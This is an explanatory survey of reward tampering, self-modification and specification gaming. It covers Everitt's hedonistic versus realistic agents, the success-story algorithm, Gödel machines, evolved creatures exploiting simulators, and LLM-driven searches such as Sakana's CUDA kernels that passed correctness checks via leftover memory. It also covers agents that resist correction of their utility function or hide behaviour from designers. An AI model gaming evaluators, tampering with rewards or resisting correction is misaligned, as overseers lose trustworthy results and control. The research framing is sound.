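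Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked this out mathematically. Their agent has a utility function, which assigns each possible history a number from 0 to 1. It adds up these numbers over all future steps, discounted by a factor γ. At every step, the agent may also replace its utility function with a different one. Write uₜ for the present function and uₜ₊₁ for the one it chooses for the next step. Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas for the value of an action:

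- hedonistic: expected value of uₜ₊₁(history) + γ × later value, which judges each step by the function in force after it
- ignorant: expected value of uₜ(history) + γ × later value, assuming that the present policy goes on choosing the actions
- realistic: expected value of uₜ(history) + γ × later value, allowing for the way the modified agent would act

A policy is the agent's complete rule for choosing actions. The last two formulas use the current utility function even for steps after the agent has replaced it.

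Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a constant amount per step is worth ten times that amount in total. The agent expects an average reward of 0.5 if it keeps trying to win. With the new function, it would have no reason to prefer good moves, and its average reward would fall to 0.1.

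| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | gives the command |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | plays on |

The hedonistic agent tampers because it counts the future 1s as real value. Everitt and colleagues prove that always switching to a function that always returns 1 is optimal for this agent in any environment. The ignorant agent rates the two options equally because it assumes that good chess moves will follow either one, so it may damage itself by accident. Designers who assume that an agent's actions cannot affect the agent itself will typically build this kind.

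They prove that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. The agent can still rewrite its code, for example to run faster, but it won't make changes that reduce the original utility. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent of this kind would not modify its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

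Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, since they maximize the same quantity that defines good performance. The theorem is useful in practice for its conditions, which are that the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges them by its present utility function. The agent in their model knows exactly what each modification will do, but a real program often would not.

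EURISKO's selection resembled the hedonistic formula, even though it involved no planning. It ranked heuristics by their Worth after a change and had no step for rejecting the change based on their old Worth. A planning agent could in principle do better by rejecting changes that it predicts would lead to less of what its current utility function rewards.

### False evidence and an intact formula

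The theorem about realistic agents would not have ruled out H59. As Lenat describes it, H59 left the formula for Worth alone and falsified the list of discoverers that the formula used. Everitt and colleagues point out the same gap in their chess example. Their result does not cover an agent that alters the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened. If the utility function equals the reward received, the agent's present function assigns 10 to a stream of false wins and 5 to honest play, so the realistic agent tampers too.

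Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau modeled this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave an agent a "delusion box", which can replace its sensor readings with anything the agent chooses. An agent that maximizes reward will use the box, because a made-up reward counts as much as an earned one. Of the four types of agent they compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved as intended. It learns nothing new from signals it has chosen itself, so the box has no value to it.

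*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a later paper by Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, treats changes to the reward function and changes to its inputs as separate problems. Judging predicted futures by the present reward function addresses the first problem, as it does for the realistic agent. One proposal for the second is to base the reward on the agent's own estimate of the state of the world instead of the raw signal. A chess agent that has altered the scoreboard still estimates that it lost, so it gains nothing. But this approach requires an accurate model of the world, and the designer must be able to define a win in terms of that model.

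An agent that protects its current utility function also protects the mistakes in it. Suppose the designer of the robot that earns points for parking by its food wants to reward meals instead. The old function gives 190 points for parking and one for eating immediately, so a realistic agent will block the change if it can. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance to correction among the problems of realistic agents.

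If an agent is supposed to refine its utility function as it learns, switching the learning off may score higher under its present function than leaving it on. An agent can switch off exploration for the same reason. For example, a program might make a random move one time in twenty to discover better ones. By its present estimates, these random moves have a lower expected value than the moves it would otherwise choose, so it may remove the code that makes them.

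### What a protected evaluator can secure

A protected evaluator is scoring code that the parts being scored cannot change. The robot's rules show which kinds of unearned credit it prevents:

| What happens | Does protecting the scoring code prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A rule writes 9,999 into its own strength | Yes, if only protected code can write to that cell |
| A rule adds its name to the record of rules that acted | Only if protected code also keeps that record |
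| A rule makes the meal sensor report meals that never happened | No |
| The lamp rule takes an equal share of the reward for a meal | No |
| The robot parks by the bowl because the reward counts steps within reach | No |

The second row describes H59. Locking the Worth slots would not have stopped that heuristic, because it never had to write to its own. To stop it, the protected code would have had to record which heuristic was running when a conjecture appeared. Credit transfers need the same care, since Schmidhuber's PSALM3 agents took money from others without changing the total. The code that copies and deletes parts also belongs in the protected layer, because a heuristic that can switch off deletion can survive without a high Worth.

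A program can't improve any part of itself that its designer protects from changes. Designers of language-model agents that rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, also have to decide how much to protect. Protecting more code closes more routes to unearned credit, but the designer's mistakes in that code remain until a person corrects them.

A person can still correct a faulty evaluator, because it is outside the code that the program modifies. If EURISKO's formula for Worth had been wrong, Lenat could have rewritten it, and nothing in the heuristics could have prevented the change. Correction is less certain with a planning agent. If the agent can predict that a correction will lower its score under the current formula, it may act to prevent the correction, for instance by hiding the behavior that would prompt the designer to look. Protecting the evaluator's code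 does not stop this, because the agent never has to touch that code.

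## How can a self-modifying system tell whether a change helped?

A protected evaluator can record reward accurately, but the system still has to determine which of its changes raised it. One test is to make a change, measure the reward for a while, and keep the change if the reward goes up, but this can reject good changes and accept useless ones.

Suppose a program that solves puzzles for points spends 100 steps rewriting its search method. It earns nothing during those steps, and it may earn less than usual until it has tuned the new method. If it then makes a further change that only works with the new method, and its earnings double, the rewrite was worth keeping. But if the program had tested the rewrite immediately, it would have undone it. The same test could also lead it to keep a rewrite that did nothing, if the next few puzzles happened to be easy.

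A program that learns while it acts often can't test a change by running two copies of itself on the same tasks, one with the change and one without. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) treats the learner's life as a single run that can't be restarted, so the learner has only one observation for each change, the rate at which reward has come in since. Time spent on learning, and even on evaluating changes, lowers that rate.

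### Keeping only the changes that speed up reward

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, built a rule on this observation. Unlike Schmidhuber's PSALMs, which passed credit between agents, the success-story algorithm looks only at the system-level reward. It keeps a stack, a list whose newest entry is always the first to be removed. Before the program changes any part of itself, it saves the old version of that part on the stack. From time to time it runs a check:

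1. It finds the latest tag on the stack, which records the time of an earlier check and the total reward at that point. It computes the reward per step since that tag, and since the tag before it (or since the start, if there is none).
2. If the rate since the latest tag is higher, it keeps all its changes, adds a tag for the present moment and carries on.
3. If not, it restores everything it saved after the latest tag, removes the tag, and repeats the comparison with the tags that remain. If none remain, it adds a tag for the present moment and carries on.

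Changes made between two checks therefore stand or fall together. Let R(t) be the total reward at time t, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the times of the surviving tags. After every check,

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

Suppose a system has earned 100 points by time 1000. It made one change at time 600, when its total was 50, and another at time 900, when its total was 92.

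| Period | Points | Steps | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the start | 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Since the first change | 50 | 400 | 0.125 |
| Since the second change | 8 | 100 | 0.08 |

The rate since the second change is below the rate since the first, so the program undoes the second change. This restores the code from time 900, but the 100 steps spent on the failed change are lost. The rate since the first change is above the lifetime average, so that change stays.

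A change that passes one check can still be undone at a later one. If the system makes no more changes and has only 120 points by time 1500, the rate since time 600 is 0.078, below the lifetime average of 0.08, so the program undoes the first change as well.

A change also gets credit for what later changes achieve, so the algorithm can reward a change that helps later ones succeed. But the benefit has to arrive before a check removes the change. The 1994 version ran a check after every instruction, except while a self-modification was in progress. The 1997 version can let the program influence the timing. The instruction that ends a series of self-changes includes a number, and the next check happens only after that many more nonzero rewards have arrived.

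This creates a loophole, because a change can postpone its own evaluation. A change that stops all reward also stops the countdown. The program can't modify itself further while it waits, and every instruction keeps a probability of at least 0.001, so a bad change is unlikely to cut off reward forever. In the 1994 version, the program also can't change the code that runs the checks.

### Mazes, functions and locked doors

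Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the algorithm on a maze of 23 by 23 squares with seven goals. An agent had to find programs that led it to each goal, although it could sense only whether the squares next to it were free. It used Levin search, which tries programs and gives more time to more probable ones. After each success, a learning step raised the probabilities of the instructions in the successful program. The agent started with the four nearest goals and got one more after every ten rounds.

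The learning step could do harm. The simplest program for goal 5 ended with a move, while the one for goal 6 needed a jump in the same place. After learning from goal 5, the agent rarely tried a jump there. When the agent went too long without enough new reward, the success-story algorithm undid some of the probability changes and made jumps more likely again. In the first round with six goals, this cut the search from 192,000 steps to 85,000.

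| | Total steps without the checks | Total steps with the checks | Changes still in force without the checks | Changes still in force with the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities carried over to each new set of goals | 1,820,000 | 873,000 | 996 | 63 |
| Probabilities reset for each new set of goals | 1,670,000 | 1,050,000 | 377 | 61 |

Most of the improvement over plain Levin search came from the learning step. Plain search took 27.8 million steps to find all seven goals. The learning step and carried-over probabilities cut this to 289,000 steps in the first round with seven goals, and the checks cut it further to 230,000. These figures use the best of 95 learning rates for each method. The checks mattered more at other learning rates. With carried-over probabilities, the search missed some goals at many high learning rates unless the checks were used, and adding them made every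 learning rate work. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* later described earlier attempts to make Levin search learn from past tasks as heuristic and prone to overfitting. In this experiment, the checks mainly limited the damage from overfitting.

In another experiment, the program could also change how it learned. One of its instructions raised the probability of other instructions, or of itself. The tasks progressed from computing x + y to computing (x + y − z)⁸, with 1 point for each answer within 0.0001 of the right value. After about 100 million trials, the system computed the hardest function almost perfectly. By then it had made around 500,000 changes to itself, of which about 200 remained.

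Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials. That comparison overstates the algorithm's advantage, because the system had first trained on easier functions. A fairer test would give a system the same training without the checks, but they report no such run.

In another experiment, two learners shared a simulated space and had to open doors for each other before either could reach a goal. At first, the pair reached the goal about once every 300,000 cycles. After 130,000 trials, they took about a sixtieth as long, on average over four runs.

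### Luck, drift and the wrong reward

The criterion measures what happened after a change, which may have little to do with what the change caused. Suppose each step has a one-in-ten chance of earning a point, whatever the program does. By time 600 the expected total is 60 points, but in about one run in ten it is 50 or less. If a program with 50 points then makes a change that has no effect, the change will probably survive, because the earlier rate was only 0.083 points per step. Waiting longer doesn't correct the mistake, because the rate since the change settles at 0.10, which is still higher.

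Luck can also cause the system to remove a good change. In the earlier example, the system earned 42 points between times 600 and 900, or 0.14 per step. If that was a lucky stretch and the true rate was 0.10, a change at time 900 that raised the true rate to 0.12 would probably fail the next check.

Changes can be free riders too. Suppose the system in the example had also made a useless change at time 590, when its total was 49. At time 1000, the rate since that change is 51/410, or 0.124. This is between the lifetime average of 0.10 and the rate of 0.125 since the useful change at time 600, so both changes survive. The useless change gets credit for the useful one's results, much as the lamp rule got a share of the reward for a meal. It doesn't reproduce as a rule in a classifier system does, but it can take up computing time for as long as it stays.

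Drift in the environment causes similar errors. If food becomes scarce and a robot's reward drops from 0.10 to 0.02 per step, the algorithm undoes a change that triples the reward to 0.06, because 0.06 is still less than 0.10. If food becomes plentiful instead, useless changes survive. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm makes little sense where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does.

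A system can still improve while its task gets harder. In one experiment, three agents were both predators and prey, gaining a point for each catch and losing one each time they were caught. Every agent's task became harder as the others learned. Each agent lost many points over its life but still found changes that slowed its losses, which is an improvement under the criterion.

The criterion also cannot detect reward misspecification. The robot that earns a point for every step next to its food gains almost a point per step once it stops eating. A change that makes it stop eating would easily meet the criterion, and hardly any later change could improve on that rate.

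### Rewriting only on proof

*Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) describes the success-story algorithm as a method that relies on growing statistical evidence and does not guarantee that its changes are optimal. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to provide that guarantee.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the Gödel machine, which runs two programs side by side. One acts in the environment and can be any ordinary learning program, and the other searches for proofs. The proof search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the resources that computing uses, what the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function. Utility is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

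The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the machine's code. For each one, it tries to prove that

utility of making this rewrite now > utility of keeping the present code and searching on

When it finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher itself.

Schmidhuber calls the rewrites globally optimal because of the right-hand side of this inequality. A simpler rule would accept any rewrite that beats the present code, and could then get stuck with a modest improvement. Suppose the present code would earn 100 points, and rewrite X would raise this to 110 but delete the proof searcher. If the machine kept searching for a better rewrite, it would earn 125 points on average, after subtracting the points lost while searching. Because 110 is less than 125, the machine can't prove the inequality, so it doesn't make rewrite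 X. When it does prove the inequality, it has proved that waiting for any other rewrite the searcher might find would be worse on average.

The same proof covers changes to the machine's method of modifying itself. Utility counts all future reward, so a rewrite that damaged the proof searcher would have to make up for the reward lost from every improvement the machine then failed to find. Schmidhuber's design therefore needs no separate level of code to supervise the changes.

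"Optimal" here means optimal according to the axioms, and relative to what the current searcher could find in the remaining time. The theorem requires the axioms to be consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8:00 pm, and the shops close at 8:30. It can prove that it should change its plans and leave at once. If its axioms give the wrong closing time, the proof is still valid, but the shops may be closed when the agent arrives.

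The machine also takes its utility function as given. It may replace that function only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one. Like the realistic agent in the previous section, it therefore protects any mistakes in that function. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher. Staying parked beside the food earns the robot the most reward, so it could prove that it should park there and then remove its ability to find any other plan.

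### Why nobody runs one

A Gödel machine can't use an improvement unless it can prove that the change helps. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some true statements have no proof in a given set of axioms, and many others have proofs too long to find in the time available. Schmidhuber gives the example of a change that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast, which may be easy to justify because the machine only has to show that the saving is worth the short time needed to make the change. A new way of exploring an unfamiliar building is much harder to justify, because its value depends on facts about buildings that the axioms may not contain.

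Even short proofs can take too long to find. The initial searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of time in proportion to its probability. Suppose these programs are built from ten possible instructions, and the one that writes the needed proof is 20 instructions long. Its probability is 1 in 10²⁰, so the search takes roughly 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber proves that the search time grows with the difficulty of the task at the best possible rate, but this result ignores constant factors, however large. The machine can replace its slow searcher with a faster one, but only after the slow searcher finds the proof that permits the replacement.

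The 2003 paper specifies the machine and proves theorems about it without running one. Nobody seems to have fully implemented it since. The language-model agents of 2025 and 2026 that rewrite their own code use benchmark tests instead of proofs.

### Changes that make later learning harder

Even when a system's results improve because of a change, and not because of luck or drift, the change can leave the system less able to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the utility-learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

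One example is a learner that divides the points on a line into two classes using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree n can change sign up to n times, so with ten training points, a polynomial of degree 9 can match any set of labels, even random ones. A perfect match then provides no evidence that the learner will classify new points correctly. If the learner may raise the degree by one whenever its training score goes up, it can reach this point through steps that each look like an improvement.

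The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of points for which the learner can match every labeling. It is 2 for degree 1 and 10 for degree 9. Wang and colleagues consider the set of all predictors that a self-modifying learner could ever reach by changing itself. They prove that the learner keeps a standard guarantee if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that some fixed amount of data is enough to bring the learner close to the best predictor in the set, whatever the source of the data.

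Limiting the learner's flexibility at each moment isn't enough. A program that holds a single fixed predictor has a VC dimension of 0, because it can produce only one labeling. But if the program can replace that predictor with any other, the set of predictors it can reach has no limit.

Wang and colleagues also prove that some learners will lose the guarantee through their own changes, but they assume a utility function with a direct bonus for extra flexibility, which most designers wouldn't include. Without that bonus, the theorem shows only that a learner could lose the guarantee, not that it will tend to. A learner that loses the guarantee can still learn. Modern neural networks often do far better on new data than worst-case theory predicts, and Wang and colleagues don't dispute this.

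Their remedy, called Two-Gate, accepts a change only if it passes two tests:

- The new predictor must come from a set that the designer fixed beforehand, with a VC dimension of at most K.
- On separate validation data, the new predictor's error must be lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ.

Here ε is the largest error that chance is likely to introduce into a measurement on the validation data, and τ is an extra margin. The old predictor might be better than it looks by up to ε, and the new one worse by up to ε. Subtracting both errors from the required measured improvement leaves a real improvement of at least τ. So if the error starts at 30 percent, the best predictor in the set has an error of 10 percent, and τ is 2 percentage points, the learner can accept at most ten changes.

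The test is strict. ε is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted risk of a misleading sample. If K is 10, δ is 5 percent, n is 10,000 and the formula's unspecified constant is set to 1, ε is 3.6 percentage points. A change that cut the error from 20 to 15 percent would fail, because the test requires a cut of 7.2 points plus the margin. With 1,000 examples, it would require almost 23 points plus the margin.

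Two-Gate also has to be protected from the learner, which may raise its utility by weakening the tests if it can edit them. Wang and colleagues suggest making the tests unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every edit to the tests to preserve the same limit. They don't claim to have fully solved this problem, which Lenat also faced with EURISKO.

Two-Gate can bound the error on future examples, but only if past and future examples are drawn independently from a source that never changes. A robot that chooses where to go may not meet these conditions, because it also chooses what data it sees and its next room may differ from the last. The success-story algorithm works in such settings, but it merely assumes that changes that have helped so far will keep helping.

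*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to human correction. When people rate an agent's answers or train it on written principles, they give it a limited number of examples of correct behavior. If its self-edits keep adding flexibility, it may fit those examples without changing its behavior elsewhere. For instance, after ten corrections for deleting files without permission, it might learn to spare those ten files and keep deleting others. The argument relies on the same worst-case theorem, so it shows that corrections can fail this way but not how often they will.

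## What does evolution do with a fitness function that measures the wrong thing?

An evolutionary search that breeds complete candidates, as LS-1 did with its rule lists, scores each candidate by the system-level reward and doesn't have to divide that reward among parts. When such a search goes wrong, the usual cause is therefore reward misspecification.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results from researchers who breed programs, simulated creatures and robot controllers. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose a "greatest hits" collection, which a journal published in 2020. Researchers had no reason to submit runs that went as planned, so the accounts show how a fitness function can go wrong but give no basis for estimating how often this happens.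 Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between the intended and the measured goal is probably the field's most common surprise, and they leave a survey to future work.

### Falling instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, each with a small neural network that drove its joints. To get walkers, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movements, but the creatures became tall and stiff and fell over. Some somersaulted, which carried them further.

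If fitness is average speed, a tall creature that falls over can outscore one that crawls. Suppose a rigid tower 10 meters tall topples sideways in a 10-second trial. Its center moves 5 meters, so it averages 0.5 meters per second despite lying still for most of the trial. A small creature that crawls at 0.2 meters per second covers only 2 meters. Doubling the tower's height doubles its score, so any mutation that adds height helps at once, while a leg is useless until its blocks, joints and controller work together.

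Sims still measured fitness by speed but changed how each trial began. The program first switched off friction and muscle forces and let each body collapse until its center of mass stopped sinking. A tall body therefore started the trial lying down and could not gain speed by falling over. The runs then produced creatures that moved by crawling, hopping and rocking.

Krcah had more trouble when he bred creatures for jumping on a different simulator. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its center of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest, and some scores rose nearly tenfold. The new winners had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which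 swung the foot high into the air. Scoring the height of whichever block was lowest at each moment would have given this trick little credit, because the head was near the floor when the foot was high.

### Errors in the simulated world

A fitness function can describe the goal well and still reward the wrong candidates if the simulator is faulty. Sims scored swimming creatures by speed, and some reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. His simulator calculated motion in short steps, and the errors built up when a part moved fast, so twitching gave the creature extra energy. Other creatures knocked two corners of their bodies together, which triggered a collision error that threw them into the air.

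In 1997 Feldt evolved controllers for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. These controllers produced a force too large for the simulator to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero and the simulator scored a crushing force as a perfectly gentle landing.

Such errors can be very rare and still decide the outcome of a run, because selection spreads bodies that score higher by exploiting them. Sims typically bred 300 creatures for 50 to 100 generations and replaced four-fifths of them each time, so a run tested roughly 12,000 to 24,000 bodies. If one body in 10,000 triggers an error, a run has a 70 to 91 percent chance of producing at least one such body.

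Fixing one error in a fitness function may only expose another. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, but the next results broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

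### Tests that accept the wrong output

GenProg repairs faulty programs by breeding variants and counting how many tests each passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. The program would have failed a test that also compared the numbers in the output with those in the input.

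In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the right answers, which were stored in text files. One program deleted the files. The function then gave every program a perfect score, so selection could no longer distinguish between them. Deleting the files is closer to what H59 did in EURISKO than to falling over, because it changed the evidence that the score depended on. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behavior eventually led GenProg to working repairs.

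Charles Ofria twice had to replace a test meant to keep a population of self-copying programs from copying themselves any faster. His system measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the population had come to consist of programs that stopped copying when they received those inputs.

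Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. The programs that spread now sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying and sometimes did not. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. The problem ended when he tracked copying rates in the normal environment and removed any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

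A suspiciously good score can also be genuine. Babak Hodjat's system solved a multiplexer problem, the kind of task on which researchers tested XCS, with fewer rules than seemed possible. The experimenters expected to find a fault in the fitness calculation, so they ran the solution on every possible input. It was right every time, because it used the order in which the system evaluated its rules. Few practical tasks have a small enough set of inputs for such a complete check.

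### Programs that survive because mutation rarely hurts them

A candidate's score does not fully determine how far it spreads, because its offspring have to score well too. In genetic programming, researchers noticed that programs kept growing and filling with code that did nothing.

Suppose two programs have equal fitness. One has 10 instructions, all essential, and the other has the same 10 plus 90 useless ones. Suppose also that a mutation changes one instruction at random and ruins the program if that instruction is essential. Every mutated child of the short program then fails, while 90 percent of the long program's mutated children still work. The long program therefore leaves more successful descendants, even though it does the task no better.

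Useless code slows the improvement the designer wants, because most mutations no longer change what the program does, and it makes each test take longer. When researchers let populations evolve their own mutation rate, the rate fell to zero, which protected the next generation from harmful mutations but ended adaptation. Both are cases of local-global divergence, and correcting the fitness function's description of the task would not remove them.

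### When getting closer leads to a dead end

Even a fitness function that scores finished candidates correctly can lead the search in the wrong direction along the way. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) calls this deception and tests it with a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four for the direction of the goal. Its fitness depended on how close it was to the goal when time ran out.

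Only a robot that reaches the goal can get the best score from this function. But suppose a dead end stops 2 meters from the goal, behind a wall, while the open route first leads 8 meters away. A robot that has learned the first half of the open route scores worse than one parked in the dead end, so selection removes the first robot and keeps the parked one.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the distance to the goal and rewards robots for behaving differently from earlier ones. The program keeps an archive of unusual past behaviors and gives each new robot x the score

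ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviors in the archive and the current population. In the maze, a robot's behavior is the place where it ends up. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 1 and 2 meters from its nearest neighbors scores 1.3, while one that stops 6, 7 and 8 meters away scores 7. Once several robots have ended up in the dead end, another one there earns very little.

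In the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a robot that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, while the same algorithm with the distance-based fitness function succeeded in only 3. In a second experiment, two-legged walkers bred for novelty walked significantly further than those bred with an ordinary fitness function. Lehman and Stanley point out that rewarding distance can favor walkers that fall as far forward as possible. Novelty search soon stops rewarding falls because walkers run out of new ways to fall.

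In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) conclude, much more broadly, that for most ambitious objectives, rewarding progress toward the objective does not lead to it. Because they designed the mazes to be deceptive, the gap between 39 and 3 is weaker support for this than it appears. They also define a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to solve in a reasonable time, which makes it hard to tell beforehand whether a new problem is deceptive.

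Novelty search also relies on the designer to decide which differences in behavior count. A maze of 30 by 30 squares has at most 900 places to stop, so a search for new ones covers the maze fairly soon. If the program recorded the robot's position at ten moments, it could find up to 900¹⁰ combinations, or about 3 × 10²⁹. Walls and the robot's limited speed rule out most of these, and Lehman and Stanley found that their result held when they described behavior in more detail. Critics still doubted that the method would work on much larger tasks, and Lehman and Stanley also say it will not solve every problem.

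Ignoring a misspecified objective during the search doesn't fix it either. The search program still has to check each candidate to determine when to stop, and if that check accepts an empty list as sorted, the search will stop at any candidate that returns one.

Selection by fitness can sometimes get past low-scoring intermediate steps too. Richard Lenski and colleagues bred self-copying programs in an environment where the most complex task was telling whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. About half the populations evolved a program that could do it. In several of these, the line of descent included harmful mutations, two of which cut fitness by half. The programs carrying these mutations survived ordinary selection until a later mutation completed the function.

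### Language models that write the variations

Since at least 2022, researchers have used large language models to write new variants of programs in evolutionary searches. The model reads high-scoring programs and proposes changes, and an evaluator runs and scores the results. In one step, the model can produce a working trick that random changes might never reach.

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced a system of this kind. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to automatically discover and optimize CUDA kernels, the short programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The system translated code from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into kernels and then evolved faster versions. Sakana claimed that these ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code.

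Within days, outside users tested the kernels and could not reproduce the claimed gains. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company admitted the system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user's examination of the kernels with exposing the problem.

A kernel can pass such a check without computing anything. Suppose an evaluator computes the right answer, frees the memory holding it, and then runs a kernel that allocates memory but writes nothing to it. The kernel may get the same memory, with the right answer still in it. It then appears to be correct and, because it does no work, extremely fast. If the normal code takes 10 milliseconds and the empty kernel takes 0.1, the evaluator records a hundredfold speedup.

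In its correction, which *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces, Sakana apologized and promised to revise its paper and results. It also said it had strengthened the evaluator enough to eliminate many such loopholes. This claim about the evaluator leaves open how much of the original speedup was real.

### Loopholes in mathematics

In mathematics, a program can often check a proposed object exactly, which may make fitness functions safer. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding system, on 67 problems. They most often used it to evolve programs that search for solutions, rather than the solutions themselves. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and was scored on the quality of the object it produced.

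According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known results for 23 problems, matched them for 36 and fell short on the rest. But Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the checking code. One such flaw was testing a condition at only some points when it had to hold everywhere.

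For example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function −sin²(100πx) passes because it equals zero at every one of those points, but it is negative everywhere in between. A finer grid would catch this function, but one that oscillates faster could pass the new check.

Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians, gives another example in his blog post *math discovery at scale*. They were looking for polygons in which each vertex is the same distance from four others, and their first evaluator allowed small differences between the distances. If an evaluator ignores differences below a millionth, for example, a program can produce a degenerate answer by placing several vertices less than a millionth apart, so that their distances from any other vertex count as equal.

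The most literal measure of success was not always the best one to search with. In one problem, the aim was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touched. Counting the touching pairs would measure this directly, but the count would not change if two cylinders moved from 5 units apart to 0.1. Georgiev and colleagues kept the same goal but used a score based on the distances, which rewarded such progress, and the search was faster and more successful.

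### What stricter evaluators achieved

Some misspecified fitness functions are easy to fix once someone notices the problem. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for better eviction policies, programs that save memory by discarding some of the intermediate results a language model stores for earlier text. In an early set of experiments, the programs from two of four runs scored 95.6, exactly the score of a model that discards nothing. Both programs omitted the step that cuts the list of retained entries to the permitted length, and the evaluator did not check the length. The researchers added the check, repaired both programs and tested them again.

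A later program in the same project changed code that was supposed to be locked. OpenEvolve, the open-source search system the project used, marks the section that the language model may edit. But it did not enforce this limit when the model proposed changes as edits to existing code, and its default instructions for such edits did not mention the markers. The researchers discarded the program and reported an earlier one that the search had not kept.

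Even a length check can fail if the candidate program controls what it measures. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) quotes a user of AlphaEvolve whose search had created a new type of list and redefined its length. An evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets whatever number the candidate's code returns. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to copy the entries into an ordinary list and count them there.

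The same study used a second language-model agent to criticize the experiment before the search began. The AlphaEvolve team had listed common patterns that lead to exploits, and the agent was good at finding them in a proposed evaluator. Exploits were still common during the search, so the review left fewer loopholes to close but did not eliminate them.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system that checks candidates during the search. After a candidate passes the evaluation, a separate agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper bars candidates that fail this inspection from becoming parents. Otherwise, a candidate with an inflated score could become the parent of most new candidates and spread its exploit through the population.

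The inspection has to be very reliable to prevent this. If a run produces ten exploits and the inspector catches each with a probability of 95 percent, at least one will get through 40 percent of the time, and it may have the highest score in the population. The surviving exploits will tend to be those the inspector finds hardest to recognize, which is a milder version of what happened in Ofria's test environment.

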